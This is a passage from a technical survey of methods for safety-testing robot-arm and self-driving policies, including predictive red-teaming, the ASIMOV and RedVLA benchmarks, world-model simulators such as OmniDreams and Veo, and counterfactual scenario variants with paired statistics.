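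Their method, RoboART, starts with images from the beginning of ordinary runs. An image generator edits each one according to an instruction such as "add a person close to the table". It makes four versions, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all. The program then feeds the edited image to the policy and reads out its embedding, the list of numbers that the policy's network uses internally to represent what it sees. It compares this list with those from the training images:

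unusualness = 1 − cosine similarity to the nearest training images, averaged over the nearest few

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. An edited image therefore scores high if the policy represents it very differently from anything in its training data, even if a person would barely notice the change.

The program still has to turn unusualness into a success rate. Both of the policies that Majumdar and colleagues tested succeeded in about 65% of ordinary grasping attempts. They therefore set a threshold that flags about 35% of ordinary images as unusual, and predict:

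success under the change = 1 − share of edited images above the threshold

If 90 of 100 images with a higher table were above the threshold, the predicted success rate would be 10%.

The researchers checked RoboART's predictions with more than 500 real trials, covering twelve changes to lighting, background, nearby objects and table height. For one policy, raising or lowering the table cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to it made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that table height would matter much more. Its predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for this policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between the predicted and actual order of the changes were 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

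Majumdar and colleagues say that errors of roughly this size are expected with about 20 real trials per change. With 20 trials, the error in a measured success rate averages at most about 9 points, so chance could explain most of the first policy's 10-point error but is unlikely to explain a 19-point error. The method is therefore better suited to choosing which conditions to test on the robot than to replacing those tests.

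The predictions were useful for training. The team collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to perform worst: blue light, a different table height and a blue background. After further training, success rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under other colours of light and background for which the team had collected no new data.

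The method assumes that a policy fails when an image looks unusual to it, but a robust policy may handle such an image well. A policy can also fail in a familiar-looking scene, for example when a cup is much heavier than it looks. RoboART examines only the first moment of a run, whereas the Veo-based simulator in the next section generates the images that follow. When RoboART edits images, changing the lighting leaves the old shadows in place, and an added object may not match across camera views.

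A further limit of the success rate is that it does not show whether the arm kept a safe distance from the person near the table. The policy's success rate barely changed when that person was present.

### Finding hazards in hospital records

Testing for harm requires a list of things that can go wrong. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic safety" for the many commonsense rules that are hard to list in full. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy or point a knife at a person. These rules depend on context as well as the object. Picking up a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but not for one clearing a dining table.

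The ASIMOV benchmark takes many of its hazards from the US National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which collects reports from about 100 hospital emergency departments. A language model turns each report into a situation and several possible actions. In one example, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the model being tested has to judge whether he should forget to use the guard. For another part of the benchmark, an image generator adds hazards to ordinary pictures of homes and offices.

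*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version, ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images that test whether a model respects a robot's physical limits. Five people labelled each written scenario and each video, and the researchers removed cases where the labels differed too much.

Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the most likely type of injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. They were less accurate at judging how an action would change the risk, and the best model scored 74%. They also recognized risks less accurately in videos than in text, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5.

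Models did worse on physical limits. For example, a model might be told that its arm can lift at most 10 kilograms, then asked to point to the objects it can safely pick up. Models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller models generally did worse, which matters because robots often need small, fast models. These tests date from September 2025, so newer models may do better.

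ASIMOV tests whether a model recognizes danger, not whether a robot avoids it. A model could correctly answer that a knife should not point at a person and still make a robot arm swing a knife towards someone. The hospital records don't provide the missing exposure data either, because they count injuries but not the times the same situation ended safely. They also mostly describe accidents that people had without a robot.

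### RedVLA: placing hazards in the robot's path

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what the arm does. It starts with a LIBERO task that the policy can normally complete, adds one object that creates a risk and leaves the instruction unchanged. For example, the policy may have to pick up a bowl with a knife resting on its rim.

The program first uses ordinary runs to find where the gripper travels, grasps things and makes repeated small movements. It puts the new object in one of these areas, since the gripper may never come near an object placed at random. It also checks that the unsafe behaviour can occur and that the original task is still possible. The program then runs the policy and, if nothing unsafe happens, moves the object closer to the gripper's path. It tries this up to ten times.

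The tests cover three patterns of unsafe behaviour. Some are single events, such as grasping a knife or knocking over a bottle. Others build up, as when an arm keeps pressing against a blocked drawer with more than 100 newtons of force. The rest depend on the order of events. For example, turning on a stove and then putting a book on it breaks a commonsense rule, even though each movement might be fine on its own.

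Zhang and colleagues tested six policies: OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, VLA-Adapter, VLA-Adapter-Pro, π0 and π0.5. Rates of unsafe behaviour ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5. Most of it happened while the arm was doing its task or trying to. In the altered scenes, π0.5 completed its task in 62.1% of runs, so more than half of its runs must have been both successful and unsafe.

These figures come from searching for failures, so they are not failure rates for real use. Allowing several attempts also seems to raise them. When Zhang and colleagues replayed the scenes they had refined for π0.5, the policy behaved unsafely in 59.3% of single runs, but in 87.7% of scenes it behaved unsafely at least once in five runs.

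More capable policies had higher rates of unsafe behaviour. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks and had an unsafe behaviour rate of 90.5%, compared with 76.5% and 64.9% for OpenVLA. One likely reason is that a policy has to reach the bowl before it can pick up the knife on top of it.

As with crashes, it matters whether a competent system could have avoided the failure. In one of the ten groups of scenes, none of the six policies completed the task. Zhang and colleagues say the arm went for the added object instead of the right one, and that the task was still possible. They may be right, but a successful run by a person controlling the arm would be more convincing.

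Similar problems occurred on a real Franka arm running π0 and π0.5. With a knife on the target object or cups in the way, the arm behaved unsafely in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. The team also trained a monitor to stop the arm when the policy's internal signals suggested danger. In simulation, the monitor reduced unsafe behaviour from 90.9% to 31.4% on familiar tasks and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new ones, but ordinary task success fell by 4 and 10 points respectively.

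### Choosing a method

| Method | What it varies | What it needs | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Red-Teaming | The shape of one object | A physics simulator with accurate contact and a 3D model of the object | Harm during a successful run; failures caused by lighting or instructions |
| RedVLA | The position of one added object | A simulated scene, a list of hazards and a test for each | Hazards missing from the list; hazards that the policy is too weak to reach |
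| Predictive Red Teaming | The appearance of the scene | Camera images, an image editor and the policy's internal embedding | Changes that the cameras cannot see; failures that begin later; harm |

A team could combine these methods, for example by using edited images to choose a few difficult conditions and then searching for object shapes that make the policy fail under each. It could also draw hazards for RedVLA's list from ASIMOV's injury reports, although someone would have to write a simulator test for each one.

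Even combined, these methods would miss a case where a person reaches under a pan as the robot arm lowers it. RedVLA's hazard categories cover damage to objects, the robot and the surroundings, and misuse of dangerous items, but not injury to a person. Predictive Red Teaming can add a person to an image, but that person never moves, and ReGen's manipulation scenes have the same limit. To test this case, a simulator would need a person who moves and reacts to the arm, and a way to judge how badly the contact would injure them.

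## Learned world models that generate sensor data

A learned world model can generate the moving people and animals that ReGen's manipulation scenes lack, without hand-built objects or movements. If its training videos include people reaching across tables and stepping off kerbs, a tester can request such a scene in words or with an edited photograph. But the tester can no longer be sure that simulated objects follow known equations.

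### From an action to the next image

A closed-loop test with a world model repeats four steps:

1. The policy receives the current camera images and chooses an action. Some policies also receive lidar data, which gives distances measured with laser pulses.
2. The simulator works out where that action takes the car or the robot arm.
3. The world model generates the next few images from the new position, keeping them consistent with the earlier ones.
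4. The policy receives those images and acts again.

The best-documented systems generate images by latent diffusion. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind study, describes how Google's video generator, Veo 2, does this. One network compresses video into a much smaller set of numbers, called latents. A second network is trained to remove random noise from latents. To generate a video, the program starts with pure noise, applies the second network repeatedly, and decodes the result into images.

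*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), the technical report on a driving world model, gives a training formula. If x is the latents of a real clip, ε is random noise and t is a number between 0 and 1, the network receives the mixture:

xₜ = (1 − t)x + tε

The model learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the real clip to the noise. Subtracting t times a perfect prediction from xₜ would give back x exactly. When the input is nearly all noise, many different clips could have produced it, so a generator usually takes many small steps to reach one. NVIDIA trained a faster version that takes two steps.

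A video generator used as a simulator also has to follow the policy's actions. The DeepMind team trained Veo further on robot recordings to generate images from the current image and a series of future robot poses. If the policy moves the gripper 5 centimetres to the left, the gripper in the video should do the same. The model also has to predict what happens to a cup in the gripper's way, because the poses do not specify it.

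Policies that use several cameras need consistent views. The DeepMind team tiled the four camera images into one large picture so that Veo generates them together. OmniDreams keeps the views separate and links them with attention, an operation that lets each part of a network's input draw on other parts. Each view draws on its own past images and on the other views at the same moment. With four cameras and eight time steps, this takes 384 comparisons, instead of the 1,024 needed to compare all 32 images with one another.

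### OmniDreams: painting over a map

In June 2026, NVIDIA released OmniDreams, which it built by training its general video model, Cosmos, on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. OmniDreams runs inside AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source driving simulator, and supplies images to policies such as Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model for driving.

OmniDreams starts from one real or edited image. It generates later images from its own recent images, a text prompt describing the weather and lighting, and a "world-scenario map". The map is a simple drawing of the scene from each camera's viewpoint, with lines for lanes and boxes for other road users. AlpaSim redraws the map after each action. If the car steers left, the lane lines in the drawing shift right, and OmniDreams generates a realistic street to match.

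AlpaSim therefore tracks where everything is. A tester can place the box exactly 10 metres ahead, and a car hidden behind a lorry stays on the map. This addresses two weaknesses of purely learned simulators, although the generated picture may still not match the map. The prompt changes only the scene's appearance. A prompt for snow makes the road white, but tyre grip stays the same unless the tester also changes the vehicle physics.

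Objects missing from the map are harder to simulate. When NVIDIA's researchers edited an unusual object into the first image, the video often developed artefacts because the image contained an object that the map lacked. They then trained a variant of the model with some of the moving road users' boxes randomly removed, so that it learned to continue an object's movement from the images alone, and the inserted objects moved more naturally. But an animal added this way is still missing from AlpaSim's map, so a collision with it would show up only in the video.

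#### Speed and reaction time

NVIDIA measured the speed on its GB300 data-centre chips, with images of 704 by 1,280 pixels:

| Cameras | Chips | Images per step | Time per step | Images per second, per camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 118 ms | 68 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 1,289 ms | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 330 ms | 48 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 151 ms | 105 |

NVIDIA defines real time as 30 images per second, so one chip is enough for one camera and four chips are enough for four.

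The number of images per step affects safety tests more than generation speed does. Sixteen images cover 533 milliseconds of driving, and AlpaSim fixes the paths of all the vehicles for that period before OmniDreams generates the images. So in NVIDIA's closed-loop comparison, the policies could make a new plan only every 533 milliseconds, instead of the usual 100. If a hazard appears at the start of a step, the policy cannot respond until the next step.

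In the 12-metre cut-in from the search section, a driver who reacts in half a second has to brake at 2.9 m/s². Adding a 533-millisecond delay raises that to about 5.1 m/s². In the wrong-way case, the cars get 33 metres closer during the delay. The simulator's delay would therefore cause some of the crashes in a simulation like this. NVIDIA aims to reduce the step to a single image.

#### Image quality and long runs

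NVIDIA measured realism with the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real videos. The fast single-camera version scored 24.8, and a slower version that generates whole clips at once scored 26.8 (lower is better). NVIDIA also ran a standard vehicle detector on the generated images. The detector scored 0.400 out of 1 on images from the fast version and 0.378 on images from the slow one. NVIDIA concludes that making the model real-time did not reduce its quality.

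However, those scores come from the original decoder, the network that turns latents back into images. To reach the speeds in the table, NVIDIA used a lighter decoder, which raised the FVD from 24.8 to 45.4 and lowered the detection score to 0.376. The vehicles were still almost as easy to detect, but running in real time made the video somewhat less realistic. The comparison also omits the detector's score on the real clips, so it does not show how much harder the generated images are for a policy to interpret.

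Quality also falls as a run continues. A world model builds each new image on its own earlier ones, so small errors accumulate. NVIDIA reduced this problem by training OmniDreams on its own output and by using a teacher model trained on longer clips. Between the first and last five seconds of a 20-second run, the FVD rose from 96 to 268 with this teacher and from 109 to 409 without it. NVIDIA reports that runs can last several minutes without obvious visual collapse, but the images become measurably less realistic well before then. If a policy makes a mistake 18 seconds into a run, the tester has to check whether degraded images caused it.

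OmniDreams directly uses only the first image and about the last second of driving, which is 24 images with one camera or 32 with four. If a car is hidden behind a lorry for three seconds, it will reappear in the right place because of the map, but it may look different.

#### Ranking driving policies

NVIDIA tested whether OmniDreams ranks policies in the same order as NuRec, its simulator based on 3D reconstruction. The researchers ran four policies through 501 scenes of 20 seconds each and changed only the source of the images. Three policies were Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras, and the fourth was a driving policy NVIDIA made by retraining OmniDreams. By the combined count of collisions and road departures, the order was the same in both simulators, with the retrained OmniDreams first, followed by Alpamayo with four, two and one cameras.

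The comparison includes no real driving, so it does not directly show that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world, although the technical report treats it as direct evidence of this. NuRec is a reasonable substitute for real driving close to the recorded route, and the test counted incidents only when the car was within 4 metres of that route. Two random orderings of four policies would also match one time in 24, and a policy can be expected to drive worse with fewer cameras. The winning policy might have an advantage on images from the model it came from, but it also came first in NuRec.

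NVIDIA compared only the realism of the images farther from the recorded route. NuRec's FVD rose sharply with distance, while OmniDreams's was much more stable. Generated images are most useful far from the route, for example when a policy swerves around a wrong-way car that the original driver never met. But there is no reference for checking whether the policy would behave the same way on a real road.

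OmniDreams also needs much more computation than NuRec. A possible compromise is to use NuRec for the geometry and a version of OmniDreams to repair NuRec's images. NVIDIA trained a version that removes blur and ghosting from reconstructed views and fills in missing regions.

### World models at Waymo, Wayve and Baidu

Waymo announced its own world model in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive 3D environments, and engineers can control it in three ways:

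- **Driving action.** The simulated car follows specified driving inputs, including routes that differ from the recorded one.
- **Scene layout.** Engineers can change the road, the traffic lights, and the position and behaviour of other road users.
- **Language.** A written prompt can change the weather or time of day, or create an entirely artificial scene.

Waymo's model, which is based on Genie 3, generates lidar data as well as camera images. Genie 3 was trained on ordinary video, which has no lidar data, so Waymo trained it further to produce the 3D measurements that Waymo's sensors would return. The model can also turn a dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have detected. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a car going the wrong way. The wrong-way simulation begins with a recording of a real event and then switches to generated camera and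 lidar data, so the Waymo car can take evasive action that is not in the recording.

These examples show a wide range of scenes, but not how accurate the scenes are. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement. Accuracy is especially hard to check for the rarest scenes. Waymo says the model can generate situations its fleet has never encountered, so Waymo has no lidar recordings of its own to compare with the generated data in those cases.

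The British company Wayve launched GAIA-3 in December 2025. James (2025) reports that Wayve designed it to evaluate driving systems that use a single neural network from sensors to controls, because track tests cannot reproduce the complexity of real roads. Its predecessor, *GAIA-2* (2025), generates matching video for several cameras in British, American and German settings. Engineers can control the weather, the car's motion and the other road users in the video. GAIA-2 can also take a driving model's internal representations as input.

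Baidu's Apollo World followed on 3 November 2026. Baidu sets out five criteria for a world model in IT之家's news report on the launch, *用 AI 教 AI 开车，百度 Apollo World 世界模型亮相*. The two basic criteria are that the future must follow from the past and that the simulated world must respond to actions. The model should also be physically accurate, remain stable over long runs and work in real time. In Apollo World, simulated drivers and pedestrians react to the car. The car receives generated camera and lidar data and can complete whole trips across a virtual city.

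Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) describes some cases that Baidu wants to test, including a couple who argue and suddenly lie down in the car's blind spot. This case is demanding for a world model because the simulator has to keep track of two people who no longer appear in the sensor data it generates. A model that relied only on recent images might lose them, and the simulator would then register no collision when the car drove over the spot where they lay.

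Baidu drives each new version of its software more than 700,000 kilometres on real roads with a safety operator, and releases it to passengers only if no dangerous situation occurs. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, Baidu claims that Apollo World can generate up to 100,000 kilometres a day, or 700,000 in a week. By the 3/r rule, 700,000 real kilometres without a dangerous situation bound the rate of such situations at about one per 233,000 kilometres on similar roads. The same result in Apollo World would bound only the simulated rate, which may differ from the rate on real roads.

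*Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) quotes Liang Wang, Baidu's chief architect for intelligent driving, calling a world model "an examiner of autonomous-driving safety". The launch reports give no information on how often a policy that passes or fails in Apollo World does the same on the road, so they do not show how reliable Apollo World is as a safety test.

### The Veo study: testing robot arms in generated video

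OmniDreams has a map that records where the cars are, but the DeepMind study used no equivalent for robot arms. Its version of Veo received only images and robot poses, so it had to predict whether a gripper picked up an object, missed it or knocked it over. The team checked these predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots.

The evaluation covered eight versions of a vision-language-action model, Gemini Robotics On-Device, on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. Varying the object positions, surrounding objects, backdrops and instructions gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos or were in Spanish.

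For each combination, the simulation started with the first images from the robot's four cameras and lasted eight seconds. A person then watched the video and marked it as a success or a failure. The ranking of the eight policies in the Veo simulations was close to their ranking on the real robots. The predicted and real success rates were strongly correlated, but the predicted rates were lower.

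#### Scenes that began as edited photographs

The next test used scenes unlike those in the training data. An image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, edited a photograph from the robot's overhead camera. A separately trained version of Veo then generated matching views for the other three cameras, and the policy ran in the resulting scene. The team made four types of change:

| Change | What the team added |
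|---|---|
| Background | A red, green or blue cloth |
| Small distractor | An unfamiliar soft toy, 3 to 4 inches in size |
| Large distractor | An unfamiliar soft toy, 10 to 12 inches in size |
| Object | An unfamiliar item to pick up, such as a toy jeep or a teacup |

The team then recreated the edited scenes with real objects and tested five policies in them. Comparing these results with the predictions checks the whole process, because an error in the edited photograph, the extra camera views or the video could make a prediction wrong.

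For the strongest policy, Veo predicted that the soft toys would reduce success least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object most. The real trials largely matched these predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success and a rank-violation score of 0.06, where 0 means the two orders match. These figures are uncertain because they cover only four types of change. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 14% of the time.

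Across the five policies, predictions were most accurate for changes to the background and for added toys. All the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made the policies harder to tell apart.

The videos also showed how the policies failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the strongest policy reached for a banana instead, and many of its failures with unfamiliar objects were similar. A developer could respond by collecting more demonstrations with unfamiliar objects. RoboART could use the first image to predict a drop in success, but it could not show the arm reaching for the banana.

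#### Generating hazardous scenes

For the safety tests, the team generated pairs of images and requests. They were not looking for requests that were obviously dangerous, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a separate filter can reject those before the robot moves. They wanted scenes where the danger depended on what the arm did. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each pair and kept it only if it met three conditions:

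1. The scene contains something potentially unsafe to handle, such as a sharp knife or a full glass.
2. The safe action depends on both the image and the request.
3. The request leaves something important open. It might be unclear which bottle the user means or where to put it down. The object might need a particular grip, or a person might be within reach of the arm.

In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" In the generated video, the gripper moved towards the block and touched the hand. In another scene, the instruction was "close the laptop", and the arm closed it with scissors still on the keyboard, which could break the screen. When the team recreated both scenes with real props, the real arm behaved unsafely in the same ways.

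These examples show that a generated video can reveal a real hazard before anyone is at risk, but not how often this happens. The study does not report the rate of missed or false hazards, how many scenes the team generated, how many led to unsafe behaviour in simulation, or how many of those the team tried to reproduce.

Measuring both rates would take many more physical tests. Suppose the simulator finds unsafe behaviour in 20 of 100 scenes, and recreating those 20 with props shows that 15 are real hazards and five are false alarms. To find out what the simulator had missed, the team would also have to recreate the 80 scenes that looked safe, or a random sample of them. If the arm behaved unsafely in four of the 80, the simulator would have found 15 of 19 hazards. Missed hazards matter more for safety than false alarms, and they are easy to overlook because testers have little reason to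 recreate a scene that seemed safe.

### Why a convincing video can be wrong

The DeepMind team describes several weaknesses in its system. In one video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Contact is hard to simulate, especially with small objects. Episodes last only eight seconds, too short for many household tasks, and the team considers generating consistent videos of a minute or more an unsolved technical problem.

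Contact is difficult for world models partly because a tiny difference in the image can change the outcome. *PlayWorld* (2026), which trains a world model on a robot's unsupervised play, notes that small errors in the timing, position or force of contact can lead to completely different results. If a camera image covers one metre of table with 1,000 pixels, a gripper that is 2 millimetres off target appears only two pixels out of place, and compressing the image into latents may remove even that difference. Such an error hardly affects the training loss, but it can cause a real robot to drop a cup it would otherwise have held.

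Other important quantities do not appear in the image. A full opaque bottle looks the same as an empty one. In a physics engine, the tester enters the bottle's mass, but Veo has no input for mass, so it generates whatever outcome fits its training data.

Realistic images therefore do not guarantee correct physics. *HaWMPO* (2026) found almost no correlation between an image-quality score for generated robot videos and three other measures of error, based on depth, motion and the content of the scene. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes more obvious failures, in which the scene is stable until the robot touches an object, which then falls apart or changes shape. A tester can discard such a video, but it is much harder to notice when an intact cup rises with a gripper that never held it.

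*ProWorld* (2026) calls this error an interaction hallucination. It probably occurs because robot recordings contain many more successful grasps than failed ones, so a closing gripper is usually followed by a successful lift. *ProWorld* added simulated failures to the training data to correct this.

The effect is largest for weak policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) gave world models the recorded actions of four policies and compared the generated outcomes with those in a conventional simulator. For the existing world models, the fitted relationship was:

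predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087

A policy that succeeded 10% of the time in reality would have a predicted success rate of about 18%, while one that succeeded 90% of the time would have a predicted rate of 91%. Veo's predicted rates, by contrast, were too low, so testers cannot apply one standard correction to all world models. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) also finds that predicted and real success rates do not always match, but still describes the predictions as useful for ranking policies.

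A world model that ranks policies well can still miss failures that matter for safety. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether world models reproduce how, when and how often a policy fails. In one example, moving a basket made a policy's success rate collapse in the reference environment, but the world model still predicted a high success rate. Policies in *LIBERO-PRO* also failed when objects were moved, so a world model with this weakness would miss a common type of failure.

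Human scoring limits how many videos a team can check. The DeepMind team plans to use vision-language models instead, but these can make the same mistake as the world model. In *RoboWorld*, GPT-4o gave success or near-success scores to videos in which the scene had hardly changed. A scorer like this could also accept a lift that the world model invented.

OmniDreams avoids some of these problems because AlpaSim calculates the vehicles' positions separately. But the policy still reacts to the generated images, which can contain errors that the map does not correct. For example, the map shows a car as a box without brake lights. If the car ahead slows down and OmniDreams fails to light its brake lights, the policy may brake too late.

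Even a perfect video of a robot arm would leave out some of the information a safety test needs. For example, a world model could show the arm lowering a pan onto the hand of a person reaching under it, but the video would not show the force of the contact, so a tester could not tell whether the person would have a bruise or a broken finger.

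## Counterfactual variants of a scenario

A failed run rarely shows what caused the failure. Suppose a policy hits the back of a car that stopped abruptly at dusk, on a wet road, with broken brake lights. Any or none of these conditions could have caused the crash. To find out whether the lights did, a tester can rerun the scenario with working lights and leave everything else unchanged. The rerun is a counterfactual variant, a copy of a scenario that differs from the original only in one factor chosen by the tester.

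### How to make a variant

1. Infer the conditions of the original event, including those that no sensor recorded, such as the grip of the road.
2. Change one factor.
3. Simulate the event again with everything else fixed, including the random numbers.

In a simulator, the first step may only require loading a saved state, but that state has to be complete. When Li and colleagues restarted a CARLA scenario with the cars at the same positions and speeds, the autopilot accelerated more gently than before. *CounterPlay* (2026), which describes a method for improving driving policies, also restores each simulated driver's memory of the run so far.

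A recorded drive requires more inference. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) studies how to predict, from a complete front-camera video and the path the car took, what the camera would have recorded if the car had braked earlier. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van four seconds into the video. A world model that receives only the first two seconds may generate an empty road, which is plausible but not what happened. An investigator needs a simulation that includes the pedestrian to find out whether earlier braking would have saved them.

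Simulators draw their random numbers from a sequence set by a starting value, called a seed. Two runs with the same seed get the same sequence, but they may still use its numbers for different decisions. If the policy brakes in one run and the car behind uses one extra random number to decide how to react, every later number goes to a different decision, and a cyclist on the next street may set off at a different moment. Giving each road user a separate sequence prevents this. *CounterPlay* shares random draws between its reruns so that chance differences are not mistaken for effects of driving style.

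The tester can change three kinds of thing, and each answers a different question:

| What changes | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The car ahead has broken brake lights. | Does the policy depend on the lights? |
| The policy's action | The ego vehicle brakes one second earlier. | Would earlier braking have prevented the crash? |
| The driver | Other software, or a model of a human, drives the ego vehicle. | Would a different driver have avoided the crash? |

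Changing an action can change several variables at once. *BranchDrive* (2026) reruns CARLA scenarios with the same route and seed but a different manoeuvre. Its braking version keeps the original steering, cuts the throttle, enforces a minimum brake command, and returns control to the original driving program after 50 simulation steps. According to the paper, differences between its manoeuvres reflect all of these settings, not a change in one variable. Replacing the driver changes even more, including speed, attention and reaction time.

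### Does the policy watch the car or its brake lights?

ReGen stores a scenario as a graph of causes and properties, so a tester can easily edit one property and leave the others alone. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the car ahead stops with its brake lights on, and in the variant the lights are broken and stay off. A model that judges speed from motion should respond in both cases, but one that relies on the lights as a shortcut may respond only when they are on.

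Nguyen and colleagues demonstrate this variant but do not report how a model's response changes when the lights fail. Their experiments measure the variety of the scenarios, collision rates and how well vision-language models choose an action.

A fair test should allow for some delay when the lights are off, because brake lights come on before the gap visibly shrinks. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, 25 metres apart, and each can brake at 6 m/s². The ego vehicle avoids a crash if it starts braking within one second of the car ahead. A policy that reacts in 0.6 seconds with the lights and 0.9 seconds without them uses the lights sensibly, but one that takes 1.2 seconds without them crashes. The tester should record the delay as well as whether the cars collided.

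*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) measures how far a policy's planned path moves when a single edit either removes a pedestrian from the corridor ahead or makes the scene look like night. Removing the pedestrian moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as the change in lighting did. Three policies planned to drive 12% to 37% faster in the night-style scenes, and their paths passed 0.24 to 0.47 metres closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDriveV2, the only policy that also used lidar, planned to drive 8% slower and stay farther from the pedestrian.

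The paper argues that lighting should not change what a driver does. That is debatable, because careful drivers often slow down in the dark, but speeding up is hard to defend. The researchers set their predictions using 88 frames from Boston before testing them on 148 from Singapore, where lighting again changed the plans of all five policies more than the pedestrian did. The tests don't show how many crashes these changes in plans would cause.

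### Counting matched pairs

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester simulates 200 scenarios in which the car ahead stops, once with working brake lights and once with broken ones. Collisions rise from 8 to 22:

| | Crash with broken lights | No crash with broken lights |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with working lights | 6 | 2 |
| No crash with working lights | 16 | 176 |

In 182 scenarios, the lights made no difference to whether the policy crashed, so these scenarios provide no evidence about which version is more dangerous. The evidence comes from the 18 discordant pairs, in which the outcome changed. If the lights had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 2 would be about 1 in 760. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

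If the tester treated the runs as two unrelated samples of 200, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 130 tries. Pairing matters much more when the scenarios are hard. If 60 of the 200 scenarios crashed in both runs instead of 6, collisions would rise from 62 in one set of runs to 76 in the other. The unpaired comparison would then provide little evidence of a real difference, because chance would produce one this large about one time in seven. The paired result would be as strong as before, because the 18 discordant pairs would still split 16 to 2.

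In the two scenarios that crashed only with working lights, the car may have braked hard in response to the lights and been hit from behind. Or the difference may come from randomness in the simulator that the seed does not control. The tester can check for such randomness by running every scenario twice with working lights. If some outcomes change between these identical runs, part of the 16-to-2 split may also be noise.

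The increase of 7 percentage points applies only to these 200 scenarios. The added risk on real roads also depends on how often brake lights fail and how often cars stop this abruptly. If many of the scenarios are near-copies of one another, the calculation overstates the evidence from the 18 pairs.

### Changing a recorded drive

A recording shows how other drivers responded to what the ego vehicle actually did. Suppose the ego vehicle and a car 12 metres behind it are both travelling at 20 m/s. In the variant, the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² two seconds earlier than in the recording. If the car behind keeps to its recorded path, it hits the ego vehicle after two seconds, at the moment when the ego vehicle's original driver began to brake. The policy would be blamed for a crash that an attentive driver behind might have prevented.

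The other road users therefore have to react, so keeping "everything else fixed" has to mean keeping the same drivers while letting their paths change. The driver behind should have the same reaction time and preferred gap in both versions but brake earlier in the variant. *CounterPlay* keeps the other drivers' settings fixed and lets them respond in each rerun. With a real recording, someone has to estimate those settings, and a driver modeled as unrealistically alert would hide crashes that the earlier braking could cause.

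3D reconstructions also look worse away from the recorded route. Waymo claims, without giving figures, that its world model avoids this by generating what is missing. Its engineers can then test, for example, whether a car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* offers some evidence for a different model, OmniDreams. When NVIDIA's researchers replayed the same simulated drives through OmniDreams and NuRec, OmniDreams's video lost less quality than NuRec's when the drives went far from the recorded route.

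But their measure, the Fréchet video distance, shows whether a video resembles real driving in general, not whether it shows what was on that particular street. If the ego vehicle changes lanes and can now see behind the parked van, a reconstruction may show a blur there, so the tester can tell that information is missing. A generator may instead invent an empty pavement, which gives the tester no such sign.

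NVIDIA also used OmniDreams to make counterfactual variants of a single starting scene. The researchers edited the first image, the text prompt, the map or the car's route to change conditions such as the weather, the time of day and the path driven. They report that the features they did not edit, including the road geometry and the distant background, remained visually stable, but they do not quantify this stability or test whether any policy drove differently in the variants. A policy might respond to a small unintended change that a person would miss. OmniDreams would also be awkward for the brake-light test because its map leaves out brake lights.

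One partial check is to run an object detector on the edited images, as *Beyond the Leaderboard* did. Among the edits that passed, removing the pedestrian still had a smaller effect than the lighting, 0.30 to 0.64 times as large, but this ratio was higher than for all the edits together.

### Waymo's reconstructed fatal crashes

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) replaced the human drivers in simulated reconstructions of real fatal crashes with Waymo's software. It used the February 2021 version, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

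Waymo's researchers identified 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They excluded crashes with missing records, roads that had since changed, speed limits above 45 mph or unsuitable vehicles, such as motorcycles and heavy lorries, which left 72. An outside engineering firm reconstructed these crashes from police reports and other evidence, without knowing the purpose of the reconstructions or that Waymo would use them. Waymo's software then drove one of the vehicles in each of 91 simulations. It replaced the initiator, who made the first unexpected move, in 52 simulations and the responder, who had to react, in 39.

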